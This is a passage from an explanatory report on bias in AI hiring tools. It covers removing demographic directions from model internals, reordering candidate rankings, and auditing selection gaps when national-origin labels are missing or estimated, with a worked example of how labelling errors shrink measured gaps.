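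The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two of the four models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. In settings that were already unbiased, it changed the average interview rate by at most 1.8 points. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so it suits vendors that run open-weight models but not employers that pay for a closed chatbot.

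National origin would be harder to edit out than a trait with only two groups. Separating two groups takes one direction, but separating twelve countries could take as many as eleven, and each edit removes a little more of what the model uses. The direction that separates Tamil speakers from Mandarin speakers might also encode the languages they speak, which the clinic would need to know. Karvonen and Marks tested only race (Black and White) and gender (male and female). They cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed about half of the racial bias from two small models but worked poorly when the prompt changed.

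Later work has tested whether these directions represent race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), replacing a name with another typical of the same race changed the activations much less than replacing it with one typical of a different race. Pushing the model along the same-race difference was also much less effective at turning approvals into denials than pushing it along the different-race one. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that in a hiring task, the internal signals that influenced decisions differed between demographic groups even when hiring rates did not clearly differ. Equal results in one test are therefore weak evidence that a model will treat groups equally under another prompt.

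### Balancing the ranking

Another remedy keeps the scores but reorders the list, so that recruiters see applicants from each group about equally often. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues) tested whether this leads to equal shortlists. In the study, 142 online workers in Europe chose candidates for ten jobs from lists of 10 or 20. Half the candidates had European names, and the others had names from countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey.

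The team designed both groups to be equally qualified, so ranking by fitness for the job gave them almost equal exposure. The workers still shortlisted Europeans more often. The reported disparity of 0.12 means that non-Europeans were selected at about 0.88 times the rate of Europeans. When the team moved Europeans up the list, this ratio fell to about 0.78. When they moved non-Europeans up by the same amount, it rose only to about 0.99, or nearly equal selection.

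Nearly all of the disadvantage fell on recent migrants, whose profiles listed foreign employers and universities. The workers shortlisted them 12% of the time, compared with 17% for Europeans and 18% for non-Europeans whose profiles differed from the Europeans' only in the names. Deleting names would therefore probably have made little difference. Some of the gap may come from missing keywords, since the recent migrants' profiles used less common terms for their jobs and skills, and independent raters who couldn't see the names or organisations scored them slightly lower.

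Online workers aren't recruiters and have nothing to lose from a bad hire. The team also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience, who raised concerns about foreign candidates' language skills, relocation costs and knowledge of local rules. Reordering a list doesn't address those concerns.

Making it easier to read every profile may help. Workers chose from the bottom half of the list 27% of the time when the page showed full profiles, and 22% when they had to click for details. When they relied less on rank, the gap between the groups almost disappeared. This change treats all applicants alike, whereas moving people up the list by origin would be risky under Title VII.

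### Auditing without origin labels

To compare selection rates by national origin, an auditor needs to know each applicant's origin, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Law or policy discourages this in some countries, and France avoids collecting racial statistics altogether, according to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026). Where employers may ask, people who fear discrimination may be reluctant to answer, which can hide a gap in selection rates.

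Suppose a tool shortlists 20% of non-Indian applicants, 15% of Indian applicants with few signs of origin, and 5% of Indian applicants with obvious signs. If the two Indian groups are the same size, the true ratio of the Indian selection rate to the non-Indian rate is 0.5. If only the Indian applicants with few signs answer the question about origin, the auditor measures 0.75.

The alternative is to estimate origin, as US regulators have done with race in lending cases. Their method starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. If 60% of people with a surname are Asian and 40% are White, the odds that someone with that surname is Asian are 60 to 40. If that person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to twice as large a share of all Asian Americans as of all White Americans, the odds become 120 to 40, a probability of 75%.

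Errors in such labels usually make gaps look smaller, as in the example of the vendor that guessed ethnicity from names. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, give the exact relationship:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − α − β)

Here α is the share of people labelled as group members who don't belong to the group, and β is the share of people not labelled as members who do belong. The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to who gets selected.

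The tool described earlier looks for a group of 100 among 2,000 applicants, finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 95 others. It labels almost 95% of the pool correctly. If the employer shortlists 18% of the group and 30% of everyone else, the two rates differ by 12 points and their ratio is 0.6.

| | People | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, in the group | 90 | 16.2 | 18% |
| Flagged, not in the group | 95 | 28.5 | 30% |
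| All flagged | 185 | 44.7 | 24.2% |
| All not flagged | 1,815 | 543.3 | 29.9% |

The measured gap is 5.8 points, less than half the true gap, and the ratio is 0.81, so the employer would pass the four-fifths rule. The formula gives the same result. With α at 95/185, or 0.514, and β at 10/1,815, or 0.006, 48% of the true gap remains.

An auditor who knew both error rates could divide 5.8 by 0.48 and recover the 12-point gap. But the division would also double the standard error, from about 3.3 points to about 7, so the corrected gap would be too imprecise to rule out chance.

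Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that regression, a common tool in fairness audits, also mixes the groups together, even when most race labels are right. They compared estimated and self-reported race in data on car insurance prices in North Carolina. Using the estimates sometimes made the measured price gaps larger, because the errors depended on neighbourhoods, which also affect prices.

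Estimates of origin from an applicant's writing could exaggerate gaps in a similar way. Suppose half of the Indian applicants sound non-native in writing, and a tool shortlists 10% of that half but 20% of all other applicants. Indian applicants are then shortlisted at 0.75 times the rate of non-Indian applicants. An auditor who used the same phrasing to identify Indian applicants would count only the penalised half and measure a ratio of 0.5. Names have the same problem if recruiters react to the name itself, as selectors at British medical schools seem to have done. *ℓBISG* (2026), which predicts race from lists of names, includes a separate and more complicated formula for the error when outcomes depend on surnames as well as race.

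Paired tests avoid labelling real people, because the tester decides which version of the resume has which sign. Their main weakness is that the model may not link a sign to the intended group. Keita and colleagues checked this by asking four models to identify the group in 504 of their resumes. The models identified most groups almost perfectly, but they identified the Native American group only 48% of the time. If a model penalised Native American applicants only when it recognised them, the test would show about half the penalty.

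A paired test also covers only the signs of origin the tester thought of, and it doesn't measure what recruiters do with the scores. Selection rates for real applicants reflect both the signs the tester missed and the recruiters' decisions, so an employer has reason to ask applicants for their national origin as well, on a voluntary basis, and to compare the scores of people who answered with those of people who didn't. A large difference would indicate that the answers don't represent the whole pool.
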